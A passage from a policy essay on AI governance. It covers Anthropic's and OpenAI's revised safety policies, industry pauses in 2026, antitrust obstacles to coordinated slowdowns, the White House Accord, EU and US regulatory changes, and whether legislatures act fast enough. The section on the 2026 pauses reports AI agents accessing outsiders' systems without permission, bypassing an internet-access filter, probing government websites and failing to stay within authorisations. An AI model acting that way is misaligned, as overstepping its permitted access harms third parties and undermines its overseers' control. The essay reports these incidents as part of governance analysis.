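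The timing of the change also looks awkward. Under the old policy, once a model could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic, the company had to make a case that it had reduced the risk from misaligned models to an acceptable level. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic (2026) said that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed this threshold, but that crossing it was becoming harder to rule out. Two weeks later, it replaced the threshold with a higher one, at which a model could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one. Anthropic still published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6. Williams and Freund add that the old rules gave the company a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so would place a heavy burden on it. Any rule has this weakness if the company bound by it also decides when it applies.

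Anthropic will now delay development in two situations, both of which depend on its competitors. The first is when it has, or will soon have, a model above the new threshold and has clear evidence that no one else will have one soon. It will then wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead. The second is when every competitor at that level has strong safeguards. Anthropic will then at least match those safeguards, delaying development if it needs to.

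The second commitment is a form of conditional restraint that can be stable in a trust dilemma if each company can tell what the others are doing. Anthropic warns that it will often lack this information, and it does not promise to delay when it is level with a careless rival. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, the leader has the strongest reason to cut precautions when the race is close and the teams know each other's capabilities.

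Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but later changed their minds. They had always doubted that Anthropic would pause, and they think it better to admit that a promise is unrealistic than to keep it on paper. Anthropic did not lower any existing safeguard. It also began publishing a report every three to six months on the overall risk from its models. If a decision to proceed relies heavily on the risks rivals already pose, it must be approved by Anthropic's board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an external body with a role in its governance. But the company still largely assesses itself, since it must bring in an outside reviewer only when a report both covers a model above the new threshold and leaves out important information. Williams and Freund also worry that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own promises without publishing more in return.

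Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July. One revision gave the trust power to request outside reviews and approve the reviewers. Another made explicit that the company may pause whenever it thinks fit. Version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July, still has an appendix on competitors (Anthropic, 2026). The pace of these revisions shows that a company can weaken its rules as quickly as it can improve them.

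### OpenAI's clause on careless rivals

OpenAI uses its Preparedness Framework to track capabilities that could cause severe harm and decide what safeguards they need. In April 2025, citing changes in the "frontier landscape", OpenAI announced that it might adjust its requirements if another frontier developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly and check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also said it would keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

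The clause resembles the exception Anthropic had widened six months earlier. OpenAI did not say it had copied Anthropic, but the resemblance suggests that exceptions to safety rules can spread through an industry as easily as the rules themselves. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause and named Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, among those who responded to the new framework.

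OpenAI's conditions are stricter than simply letting it match its competitors. If OpenAI follows them, the public will at least know that it has lowered a standard. But OpenAI decides whether it has met the conditions, and its minimum standard depends on what a less careful company does. If several developers adopted the same clause, one careless release could allow all of them to lower their safeguards, even if each stayed slightly safer than the company behind that release. Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (August 2026) that the rules may soon change again.

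### Staff who are supposed to object

A written policy also needs people inside the company who can stop a release. In *Ethics Suppression in AI Development*, Frimpong (2026) studied whether such people keep their influence at Google, OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft. He coded public documents and press reports for each company's ethics structures, the authority those structures had over decisions, the pressure to release products, staff's ability to raise concerns, and the outcomes.

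All four companies had visible ethics principles and review processes, but Frimpong concludes that these were often only advisory under high pressure. He cites Google's dismissal of the ethics researchers Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, and the departure of prominent safety researchers from OpenAI. He calls the pattern "ethics suppression", meaning that oversight exists but has little effect on decisions.

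The study usefully describes how oversight can fail, but it cannot show that competition was the cause. Frimpong chose companies that were under strong competitive pressure and already had documented controversies. He did not compare them with a company that had less pressure or controversy, interviewed nobody and did all the coding himself. Google dismissed Gebru and Mitchell well before ChatGPT's release in late 2022 started the current race. Frimpong found less visible conflict at Microsoft, which could mean that its system worked better, but he still treats Microsoft as evidence that mature systems are at risk.

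Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Unmitigated?*, examined documents from 200 of the world's largest listed companies and found that almost none publicly acknowledged competitive dynamics as a risk. Among companies that develop general-purpose AI, 85 per cent acknowledged discrimination but only 15 per cent acknowledged misalignment. Companies may still consider risks they do not mention, and the sample leaves out unlisted developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic.

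### The pauses of 2026

Events in 2026 offer better evidence, because companies did stop some of their work. After the attack on Hugging Face in July, OpenAI paused part of its reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for completing tasks) for two weeks. It delayed its largest planned training run of this type until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (September 2026). Anthropic halted external tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026). By the end of September, it had reported four cases in which its models accessed outsiders' systems without permission, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.

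OpenAI paused training again in September. On the 20th, an agent in training got past a filter on its internet access and queried an outside chatbot. OpenAI ended that training run and said it would pause all other training and testing in which its most capable models used tools, according to Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). The Associated Press instead linked the pause to incidents over the summer in which OpenAI's agents had probed US government websites.

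About a week later, OpenAI reportedly shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

Most of these pauses followed an incident, which supports the view that companies voluntarily hold back only after something has gone wrong. The incidents were hard to hide because they reached other organisations' systems. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy contains no promise to delay after an incident of this kind, so its managers seem to have chosen to pause rather than followed a rule.

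Two of OpenAI's decisions, however, suggest that a company's own rules can hold under competition. It shelved GPT-6.1 Astra before its public release because of a test result. On 7 August, OpenAI said it could not rule out that an earlier model, GPT-6 Astra, had reached the "critical" level for cyberattacks in its framework. It paused internal work on the model wherever that work did not meet strengthened controls, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (2026). In the second case, OpenAI seems to have acted on a threshold it had written in advance. But both decisions came after the Hugging Face attack, so they don't show what OpenAI would have done without it.

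The August pauses were also short. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, six days after restarting its largest run. A stronger test would be a long pause by a company with a rival close behind and no recent incident. Anthropic's decision in November to delay its next model by at least six weeks comes closest, but it followed months of incidents, and Karpf thought Anthropic was already winning. Both Anthropic's policy and the model by Roussel and colleagues suggest that restraint is easiest for the company in the lead.

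### Asking to slow down together

If competition keeps companies from slowing down alone, they could agree to do it together. In July, staff titled a letter "Pacing the Frontier", and Amodei gave his September essay almost the same title. He proposed three steps: outside evaluators embedded in each company, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the first, which it could take without anyone else's consent. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and said that Meta had delayed a model on its own over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026).

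AI companies may break the law if they agree to slow development. Any company can slow its own work, but the Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and customers lose something if rivals agree to improve their products more slowly. Amodei recognised the problem and said the US government would "need to issue a narrow waiver", according to the Center for AI Safety's *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*. Plaintiffs have already sued Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Google, alleging that the companies agreed to lower the quality of their products and improve them more slowly.

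A concern for safety may not help the companies in court. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association had banned its members from bidding against one another on price. It argued that price competition would lead to careless work and endanger the public, which is close to the argument about a race to the bottom in AI. The Supreme Court rejected this defence, holding that Congress had already decided in favour of competition and that anyone who wanted an exception for dangerous products should ask Congress.

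A president's promise not to sue would only partly protect the companies, because private parties and states can also bring antitrust cases. Congress has provided one possible route in the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the president sponsor voluntary agreements among companies for national defence and gives participants a defence against antitrust claims. The president would be using power delegated by Congress and would have to stay within the statute's limits. Without such an agreement, companies that want to slow down together would need a new law from Congress, whose delay they had hoped to make up for.

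### The White House Accord

On 29 September, Trump and executives from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, using the term that Trump prefers for AI. The single page of text asks companies that train and deploy frontier models to set up four layers of control:

1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during training and after release. They cover cyberattacks and biological and chemical threats, and should stop models from hacking or entering systems in unintended ways.
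2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are working.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from the internal teams and the auditor, and makes sure that the company acts on them.

Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the same six companies signed a four-point "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" after their meeting with Trump. The contents match, so this appears to be the Accord under another name. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, Londono (2026) welcomes it as in many ways a positive step towards self-regulation, but thinks it leaves other questions unanswered.

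The main unanswered question is what happens to a company that breaks its commitments. The pact carries no penalties and does not require companies to publish their audit results, according to PYMNTS's *AI Giants Sign White House’s Safety Pact With No Penalties Attached*. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, objects that nobody has said which agency will judge compliance or what would count as a failure to comply. The FTC can treat a broken public promise as a deceptive practice, but it would first have to learn of the breach and show that the promise was specific enough to have been broken.

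An audit can still be useful, because directors who receive a bad report cannot claim ignorance later. But the Accord does little to solve the problem seen in New York's emissions garages. If a developer chooses and pays its own auditor and keeps the results private, an auditor may win more work by being lenient, and outsiders will have trouble detecting that leniency.

The Center for AI Safety thinks the most important line in the Accord may be the companies' agreement to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices. This might work as the antitrust waiver that Amodei wanted. It might discourage the Justice Department from suing, but the Accord is not a statute and could not by itself stop private lawsuits. Crowell & Moring thinks the meetings could themselves raise antitrust concerns.

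The Accord may also not have been fully voluntary. The Cato Institute notes that an official on Trump's AI task force has threatened companies that do not "cooperate", which could mean that companies sign such agreements under informal pressure. If companies signed the Accord because of such a threat, it would count as bypassing democratic institutions, even though it contains sensible precautions. No public evidence shows that they did, and several signatories had already promised similar steps.

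### Private rules and public consent

Even a company that keeps all its promises is deciding how much risk other people must bear. Under version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, the chief executive and the official in charge of the policy decide whether a risk assessment is good enough for the company to proceed. A failure might harm many people who have never used the company's products. The people at risk did not choose these officials, cannot appeal the decision and cannot vote to change the policy. Outside reviewers can make the decision better informed, but they don't give the public a say in it.

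AI companies' pledges to outsiders can also lack democratic accountability. In December 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia and other developers signed up to ten "Dumfries House Principles" on human-centred AI, LaCasse reports in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*. The Ditchley Foundation, a British non-profit, drafted the principles after King Charles III invited the companies to a meeting in Scotland. The principles may be good, but neither the King nor the foundation answers to voters.

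Defenders of private standards reply that such standards often precede law and improve it. The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) states that the companies that made promises to Biden that year intended them to last only until regulation on the same issues took effect. California, New York and the European Union have since begun to require frontier developers to publish plans for managing catastrophic risks, much as Anthropic and others were already doing. Legislators could see what companies had managed to do before requiring it.

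Climate reporting developed similarly. Companies first disclosed their emissions voluntarily and inconsistently, then a task force recommended a common format in 2017, and governments later based laws on it. Saeri and colleagues cite research on a British rule that made listed companies include their emissions in their annual reports. Those companies then cut emissions by about 8 per cent compared with similar European companies. Voluntary disclosure gave regulators a starting point, but the legal duty still changed what companies did.

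The law so far requires only part of what AI companies had promised. SB 53 requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish under it. Anthropic meets such duties through a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, so it could drop its promise to pause from its voluntary policy. OpenAI also covers its legal obligations in a separate document and leaves the practices that go beyond them in its Preparedness Framework. As a result, companies are freest to withdraw the promises most likely to make them fall behind competitors.

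The reply therefore works best when a legislature does follow with a law. The 2023 promises were explicitly a bridge to regulation, whereas the Accord says only that it may make sense to turn its steps into law "over time". Trump told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. Private rules no longer serve as a first draft of the law if officials treat them as a reason not to legislate.

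Anthropic does not claim that its policy can be such a substitute. In version 3.0, it writes that the best way to carry out its recommendations is probably for third parties to oversee all the relevant developers and judge whether their safety arguments are adequate. It mentions national regulation as one form of this oversight and says that voluntary review by independent bodies might help in the meantime. Williams and Freund reasonably conclude that a company which blames a collective action problem for its weaker promises should campaign harder for binding rules.

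## Whether the first rules last

Anthropic dropped its promise to pause less than three years after making it, so a company's own rules may not last. Advocates of early standards need rules that last, because the second premise of their argument is that early action determines the outcome. For rules, this means lock-in, where an early rule persists because it is hard to change later. If this is right, whoever moves first decides how AI is governed for years, and a slow legislature will inherit somebody else's choices. Advocates of speed rely on lock-in too. Abiri sums up their plan as "win first, tidy up later", meaning that they want to secure a lead before treaties can erode it and then use it to impose rules from a position of strength.

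### How a rule becomes hard to remove

Companies may defend a rule because they have already paid to comply with it. In December 2011 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) limited the mercury and other toxic pollution that power plants could emit. The Supreme Court held in *Michigan v. EPA* (2015) that the agency should have considered the cost before deciding to regulate, but by then most plants had complied or were about to. In 2018, when the first Trump administration was preparing to undo the legal basis for the limits, the utilities' trade groups asked it to keep the limits because the industry had spent more than $18 billion to meet them. The EPA withdrew its justification for the rule in 2020 but kept the limits.

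The utilities had put much of that money into equipment they could not resell, so repeal would have saved them little. Many AI rules instead require tests, records and audits, which take up staff time for each new model. Developers would start saving as soon as such rules were repealed, so they have more reason than the utilities had to ask for repeal.

Access to a large market can also sustain a rule. Anu Bradford calls the European version the Brussels effect, and she set it out in a 2012 article and a 2020 book, *The Brussels Effect*. A foreign company follows EU rules in order to sell to Europeans, and then follows them everywhere if one version of its product costs less than two. Bradford gives five conditions for this:

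- The market is large.
- Its officials are able to enforce the rules.
- The rules are stricter than those elsewhere.
- The rules apply to something that cannot easily move away, such as consumers rather than capital.
- Companies cannot cheaply make a separate version for that market.

Phone chargers are a simple example. In 2022 the EU required new phones to have a USB-C charging port by the end of 2024. Apple had opposed the idea, but it put the port on the iPhone 15 in September 2023 and sold that phone worldwide. When another EU law made Apple allow rival app stores on its phones in 2024, it did so only in the EU. Bradford's last condition explains the difference, because software is easy to vary by country.

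Some AI rules affect a model worldwide, but companies can follow others only where the law requires it. A developer trains a frontier model once, so a duty to document the training data or protect the weights affects the model wherever people use it. But an employer can offer human review of automated hiring decisions in Germany and not in Texas. A developer can also keep a product out of Europe, as Meta did in 2024 with models that process images. The Brussels effect should therefore be stronger for duties on training than for duties on use.

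The charger case also counts against the claim in Trump's AI Action Plan that the country with the largest AI ecosystem will set the world's standards. Europe makes few smartphones, but it got Apple to change the iPhone because many Europeans buy one.

Finally, a technical standard can last because other people build on it. George Stephenson took the width of his railway tracks, about 4 feet 8 inches, from the coal wagonways of north-east England. Isambard Kingdom Brunel chose 7 feet for the Great Western Railway. A royal commission tested both in 1845 and found that Brunel's trains were faster, but Britain already had about 1,900 miles of the narrower track and only 270 of the wider. In 1846 Parliament required the narrower gauge for most new lines. The Great Western converted the last of its wide track in 1892, and most of the world's railways now use Stephenson's gauge.

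### When regulators compete

Nathalie Smuha, a legal scholar at KU Leuven in Belgium, argued in *From a 'race to AI' to a 'race to AI regulation'* (2021) that the race to AI leads to a race to regulate it. Countries want people and companies to adopt AI, and good regulation can help by reducing risks, building trust and making the law predictable. A government can therefore regulate to improve its position in the race. Smuha also asked how much regulators will compete, how much their rules will converge, and whether competition or convergence would be better.

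Competition between regulators tends to raise standards when a government regulates what companies sell in its territory. Companies cannot escape such a rule by moving, and once they comply, they may want other governments to impose it on their rivals. Competition can lower standards when a company can choose its regulator and still sell everywhere. The usual example is Delaware, where most of the largest American companies are incorporated, though few have their head offices there. William Cary, a former head of the US securities regulator, argued in 1974 that Delaware attracted them by favouring managers over shareholders. Ralph Winter, a law professor, replied in 1977 that investors would pay less for shares in badly governed companies, so managers had a reason to choose good rules.

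Winter's reply holds only if the people harmed can respond. Shareholders can sell their shares, but someone harmed by a cyberattack that used an AI model may never have dealt with the company that trained it. States could therefore relax rules on training to attract AI laboratories without much resistance from those at risk. The EU's AI Act addresses one version of this problem. It states that developers selling general-purpose models in the EU should respect EU copyright rules wherever they do the training, so a developer gains nothing under that rule by training elsewhere.

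### China's AI rules

If racing states had to forgo regulation, China should have few AI rules. Abiri finds that Chinese leaders do relax rules that might slow the spread of AI. In April 2023, the country's internet regulator published draft rules for generative AI, which produces text, images and similar content. The final version, the Interim Measures, took effect that August. It left out the draft's requirement that every service get a licence in advance and its unrealistic duty of accuracy. Reuters called it "far less onerous" than the draft. The legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang, whom Abiri cites, thinks China's leniency may give its companies a short-term advantage over American and European ones.

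The regulator kept the rest of the system, though. Companies must file details of their algorithms, undergo security assessments and keep their content in line with "core socialist values". The regulator says 346 services had registered by the end of March 2025. DeepSeek released R1, the model that alarmed many American officials, while these rules were in force.

China's example therefore refutes the strong claim that a state in the race cannot regulate AI without falling behind. It is weaker evidence about how much safety regulation a state can impose before that happens. The measures apply to services for the public and exempt research and internal use, so they hardly affect training. Many of their requirements concern political control of speech rather than catastrophic risk. A compulsory six-month safety test for every frontier model might slow Chinese developers much more. Outsiders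 also cannot be sure that the race caused the regulator to soften the draft, because Beijing makes these decisions in private, as Abiri notes.

### Biden's order lasted 448 days

President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. Most of it instructed federal agencies, but it also required developers of the largest models to report their training plans, their measures to protect the weights and the results of their safety tests. Biden based this requirement on the Defense Production Act, in which Congress lets the president collect information from industry for national defence. The requirement covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a regulation to make the reports quarterly, but did not complete it before Biden left office.

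Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, the first day of his second term. Abiri reports that the Trump administration called the order's requirements "onerous" and a threat to American technological leadership.

Little protected the order from being revoked. Its reporting requirements had not led developers to buy expensive equipment they wanted to protect, and no foreign government had made the reports a condition of selling AI. The Trump administration did keep the AI Safety Institute, which officials had set up alongside the order in the Commerce Department to test models and develop standards, but renamed it and gave it new priorities. Biden's threshold of 10^26 operations has also outlasted his order.

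### The EU postpones its own law

The EU's AI Act took more than three years to make. The Commission proposed it in April 2021, and the Parliament and the Council adopted it in 2024. It entered into force that August, but its requirements take effect in stages. The bans on certain uses of AI came first, followed by the duties on general-purpose models. The rules for high-risk systems, such as AI that helps decide who gets a job or a loan, were to apply from 2 August 2026, and the rules for AI in products such as medical devices were to apply a year later.

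On 19 November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the AI Act's high-risk rules. Its *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), usually called the Digital Omnibus on AI, explains that several governments had not yet named the authorities that would apply the Act and that the technical standards for high-risk systems did not exist. Companies would have had to prove compliance without an agreed way to do so. The Commission also presented the proposal as part of a wider campaign to cut regulation and make Europe more competitive, and estimated that the changes could save between €297 million and €433 million.

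The Parliament and the Council dealt with the proposal in under eight months. The Council settled its position on 13 March 2026 (EPRS, the Parliament's research service, 2026). The Jacques Delors Centre's *The EU’s Digital and AI Omnibus* reports that the Parliament settled its own on 26 March and that talks between the two began the same day. They reached a deal in May, and a notice reposted in PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act* justified it as a way to prevent legal uncertainty. The Parliament adopted the agreed text on 16 June (European Parliament, 2026). The text entered into force on 27 July, six days before the high-risk rules would have begun to apply.

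Elected politicians changed the proposal considerably before it became law. The Commission had wanted the starting date to depend on when standards were ready. The final law instead sets fixed dates, which Leaseurope's *New application dates high risk AI system rules* lists as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for those in products. These are delays of 16 and 12 months. The Commission also wanted companies to stop registering systems they had judged not to be high-risk, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) only shortens the form. The regulation also bans AI systems that make child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. Neither ban was in the Commission's summary of its changes.

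The Omnibus went through the full legislative procedure and the Court of Justice can review it, so it did not bypass democratic institutions. National Law Review warned companies not to mistake it for a broad pause in European AI regulation.

The outcome partly fits the idea that companies' spending on compliance helps a rule last. The EU kept the duties on general-purpose models, which companies were already following, and postponed duties that had not yet taken effect. But the lack of standards for high-risk systems also explains this pattern. And the EU did weaken one duty that had applied since February 2025. Companies had to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough, and now they only have to take measures to support that understanding.

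Engineers had built thousands of miles of railway track to Stephenson's gauge before Parliament protected it. The EU did the reverse with AI, passing its law first and leaving standards bodies to supply the technical details. Those bodies were late, which made the law easier to postpone.

### The Ombudsman on urgent law-making

The Commission normally publishes an important proposal with an impact assessment that compares the likely effects of several options. It did not do so for the AI Omnibus because it considered the amendments "technical in nature", with no options worth comparing. It did consult, receiving 718 responses to three earlier consultations on digital policy and another 513 to a call for evidence on the whole digital package.

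Critics rejected the description. The Jacques Delors Centre, a think tank in Berlin, wrote that the wider package made substantive changes without a proper assessment of their effects. *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026), from the digital rights network EDRi, argued that the Commission should have helped companies and governments apply the law instead of reopening it before some of its most important duties took effect. The Commission has a fair defence on the missing standards, since a company cannot follow a standard that nobody has written. But it is hard to see a 16-month delay to rules on hiring, credit and policing as merely technical. A full assessment would have compared the savings with what people might lose during the delay.

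The European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, investigates poor administration in the EU's institutions. Her *Recommendation on the European Commission’s compliance with ‘Better Regulation’ rules* (2025) found that the Commission had skipped impact assessments and public consultations on three proposals by calling them urgent. The proposals concerned farm policy, the smuggling of migrants, and companies' duties to prevent environmental and human rights abuses. For the last, the Commission's reason was that competitiveness was of "critical urgency", and its departments had less than 24 hours, over a weekend, to comment on the draft. Anjinho published the recommendation six days after the AI Omnibus, which she did not investigate.

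The Commission replied that its rules on preparing laws are not binding and allow exceptions in urgent cases. Anjinho objected that the rules do not define urgency, so the Commission's leaders could treat almost any situation as urgent. In April 2026 the Commission listed the factors it would consider, including "political context". The European Ombudsman's *Decision on the European Commission’s compliance with its ‘Better Regulation’ rules* (2026), which closed the cases on 23 June, calls that factor too vague and finds that the reply does too little to stop urgent law-making from becoming the norm in the EU. Anjinho confirmed her finding of maladministration, but she cannot force the Commission to change. *EU watchdog response to civil society CAP concerns* (2026), by the EEB, an environmental group that had complained about a later farm proposal, quotes her telling the Commission that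 campaigners' concerns suggest the problem may extend beyond the three proposals.

Her findings cannot settle whether the Commission prepared the AI Omnibus properly, particularly because the Commission justified skipping the assessment on different grounds. It did ask for the law to take effect "as a matter of urgency", as Arendt's *EU Commission unveils Digital Omnibus* notes, but the approaching August deadline made that request reasonable. The cases show how the language of a race can weaken law-making even when no one bypasses democratic institutions, because if competitiveness is always urgent, officials can always find a reason to leave out evidence that legislators need.

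### Whether statutes outlast decrees

An executive can usually undo a decree, meaning a rule it made alone, as easily as it made it. Repealing an American statute normally requires the agreement of the House, the Senate and the president. If each has a 50 per cent chance of wanting repeal and decides independently, the president has a 50 per cent chance of revoking a decree, but the chance of repealing a statute is 0.5³, or 12.5 per cent.

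The advantage shrinks if the same pressure affects everyone who has to agree. If the president and both chambers always wanted the same thing, the statute would be no safer than the decree. Fear of losing a race can move all three at once. The Omnibus suggests that something similar can happen in Europe, where the Commission, the Parliament and the Council all came to support a delay within months.

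| Rule | Who made it | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 | The US president | His successor revoked it after 448 days |
| EU AI Act | The Parliament and the Council | They postponed its high-risk duties within two years and kept the rest largely in place |
| Colorado's AI Act | The state legislature | The legislature replaced it before it took effect |
| China's Interim Measures | The internet regulator and six other agencies | The regulator was still building on them in 2025, when it added rules on labelling AI content |

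These four cases do not show that statutes last longer. Two legislatures weakened their own laws before the main duties began, while a Chinese regulation with "interim" in its title stayed in use. But the American government changed hands in those years and the Chinese one did not, so the fate of Biden's order may have had more to do with the 2024 election than with its legal form. All four rules are only a few years old and come from very different political systems.

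A comparison within the United States avoids some of these problems. In March 2025 Trump asked Congress to repeal the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, which Biden had signed and which subsidises semiconductor factories, but Congress did not. He had needed only his own signature to revoke Biden's AI order. But the subsidies had supporters in the states that were getting the factories, and the reporting duty in Biden's order had no similar support. Trump's officials were also still able to renegotiate some of the grants. Some executive orders last a long time too, such as President Bill Clinton's 1993 order on how the White House reviews regulations, which has survived several changes of party, probably because each new president found it useful.

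A statute seems to protect a rule against a single hostile president, but not against a broad change of opinion. The argument for early standards depends on their having at least that much protection, which an executive order does not provide.

### Early rules that last and are wrong

Some early rules do last, and that can be worse, because the difficulty of repeal protects outdated laws as well as good ones. The Electronic Communications Privacy Act of 1986 let the police obtain emails without a warrant once a provider had stored them for more than 180 days, though they needed one for newer emails. Storage was expensive then, and legislators assumed that people had abandoned any messages they left on a provider's computers for that long. Within twenty years people were keeping their whole correspondence there. In 2016 the House voted 419 to 0 to require a warrant for all emails, but the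 Senate never voted on the bill.

Biden's threshold of 10^26 operations could cause a problem for AI like the one Stephenson's gauge caused for railways. Biden's executive order set the threshold as a stopgap until the Commerce Department defined something better, but the department had not done so when Trump revoked the order. California and New York nevertheless used the same number in their laws on frontier developers, and it appears in the FRONTIER Act in Congress.

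A shared threshold for training computation lets a developer tell at once whether all these laws apply to it. But training computation is becoming a poorer guide to danger. Developers can also make a model more capable by letting it compute for longer when it answers, or by distilling it from a larger model, so a dangerous model could fall below the threshold.

Advocates of early standards face a dilemma. A president's rule that disappears under his successor does not lock in the result, but one that lasts also preserves the mistakes officials made while writing it with little time and no vote. An early rule is safest when its makers' mistakes do little harm, so someone must have the authority and the duty to correct it. Legislatures in the EU and California acted early but also arranged for someone to revisit their thresholds. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic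 risk above a lower threshold, 10^25 operations, which the Commission may change under delegated power. California's legislature told a state agency to review the law's definitions every year and recommend changes.

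## Whether legislatures and courts are too slow

Scholars of technology policy use the term "pacing problem" for the gap that opens when a technology changes faster than the law. AI looks like an extreme case. Andrew Freedman, chief executive of Fathom, a non-profit that promotes independent checks on AI models, says that AI "moves faster than any law can keep up with" (Fathom, 2026).

METR measures the speed of AI progress by how long a skilled person would need to do the tasks that a model succeeds at half the time. *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) estimated that this length had doubled every 89 days since 2024. In May, the UK's AI Security Institute used a stricter version of the measure and put the doubling time at about four months. California took 265 days to turn SB 53 from a bill into a law. At those rates, the tasks that AI could handle became roughly four to eight times as long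 in that period.

Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, privately briefed members of Congress in September 2026. Asked how long they had to act, he replied, "Maybe a year, but not much more than a year", according to NDTV Profit's *'Godfather of AI' Geoffrey Hinton Warns Congress To Act* (2026). He said that many researchers now expect superintelligence within a few years, and that AI had begun to design better AI. That week, 107 House Democrats asked the Speaker to cancel a recess and vote on AI safeguards, but the House adjourned for the midterm elections.

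Congress has passed little on AI. Slaughter and May's *Frontier AI And Federal Cybersecurity Oversight* (2026) confirmed in October that the United States still had no comprehensive federal AI law. By mid-June, Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026), which covers selected topics, listed only one enacted statute, the TAKE IT DOWN Act. The act requires online platforms to remove sexual images posted without the subject's consent, including AI-generated ones.

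Hinton's estimate of a year is an informed guess. In 2016 he said hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years, but hospitals are still hiring radiologists. He also took his warning to Congress because he wanted it to act. His estimate supports bypassing Congress only if Congress could not pass a suitable law within about a year.

### How long AI laws have taken

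The table compares AI laws with two statutes that Congress passed in a crisis.

| Law | Main dates | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Introduced January 2025, signed September 2025, in effect January 2026 | 9 months to signature, 12 to effect |
| New York RAISE Act | Introduced March 2025, signed December 2025, takes effect January 2027 | 9 months to signature, 22 to effect |
| Illinois SB 315 | Introduced January 2025 at the earliest, through the legislature in May 2026 | Under 17 months to passage |
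| Connecticut SB 5 | Session opened February 2026, through the legislature by early May | About 3 months to passage |
| Federal TAKE IT DOWN Act | First introduced June 2024, signed May 2025, platforms' duties from May 2026 | 11 months to signature, 23 to full effect |
| Federal bank rescue | Proposed 20 September 2008, signed 3 October | 13 days, with immediate effect |
| Federal CARES Act | Introduced 19 March 2020, signed 27 March | 8 days, with immediate effect |

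California and Connecticut look slower when their first attempts are counted. California enacted SB 53 nearly 20 months after the introduction of SB 1047, a stricter bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024. Connecticut's Senate passed broad AI bills in 2024 and 2025, but both died in the House after Governor Ned Lamont objected. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in just over three months, and Governor Kathy Hochul then spent six more months negotiating changes that brought it closer to California's law.

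So a state legislature can pass a frontier AI law within Hinton's year, and much of the delay in these states came from governors who disagreed with the bills. Some of the wait before a law takes effect is also deliberate, to give companies time to prepare. China's internet regulator spent four months on its generative AI rules, even though it needed no vote.

### What Congress can do in a crisis

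On 20 September 2008, five days after the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed, Treasury Secretary Henry Paulson asked Congress for $700 billion to buy bad mortgage assets. His proposal was three pages long and would have barred any court from reviewing his decisions. The House rejected a longer version by 228 votes to 205 on 29 September, and share prices fell sharply. Congress passed a revised bill four days later. Even in that short time, legislators restored some judicial review and created an inspector general and an oversight panel.

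In its haste, Congress defined the assets and institutions so loosely that Paulson could drop his original plan and buy shares in banks instead. In December, after the Senate failed to advance a rescue for carmakers, President George W. Bush lent General Motors and Chrysler money from the bank fund, claiming authority under the same vague statute.

The CARES Act, the main American relief law of the COVID-19 pandemic, was worth about $2 trillion and passed the Senate by 96 votes to 0. By the end of April 2020, the government had sent nearly $1.4 billion of that money to people who had died, according to Congress's auditors. The Act also let businesses certify their own eligibility for emergency loans. The Small Business Administration's inspector general later estimated that more than $200 billion from the agency's pandemic loan programmes had gone to potentially fraudulent applicants, although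 the agency put likely fraud at about $36 billion.

These laws show that Congress's procedures allow it to act within days when enough members agree, but not that it acts before harm is visible. Both followed a disaster already under way, and both mainly spent money, which is easier to write into law than a test for dangerous models. Representative Sam Liccardo, a Democrat from Silicon Valley, complained that Congress was again waiting for documented harm, as it had with social media. If the first serious AI disaster were irreversible, a fast response afterwards would do little good. This is the best argument for the third premise, but it concerns what persuades legislators to act rather than how quickly they can act.

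### How quickly courts act

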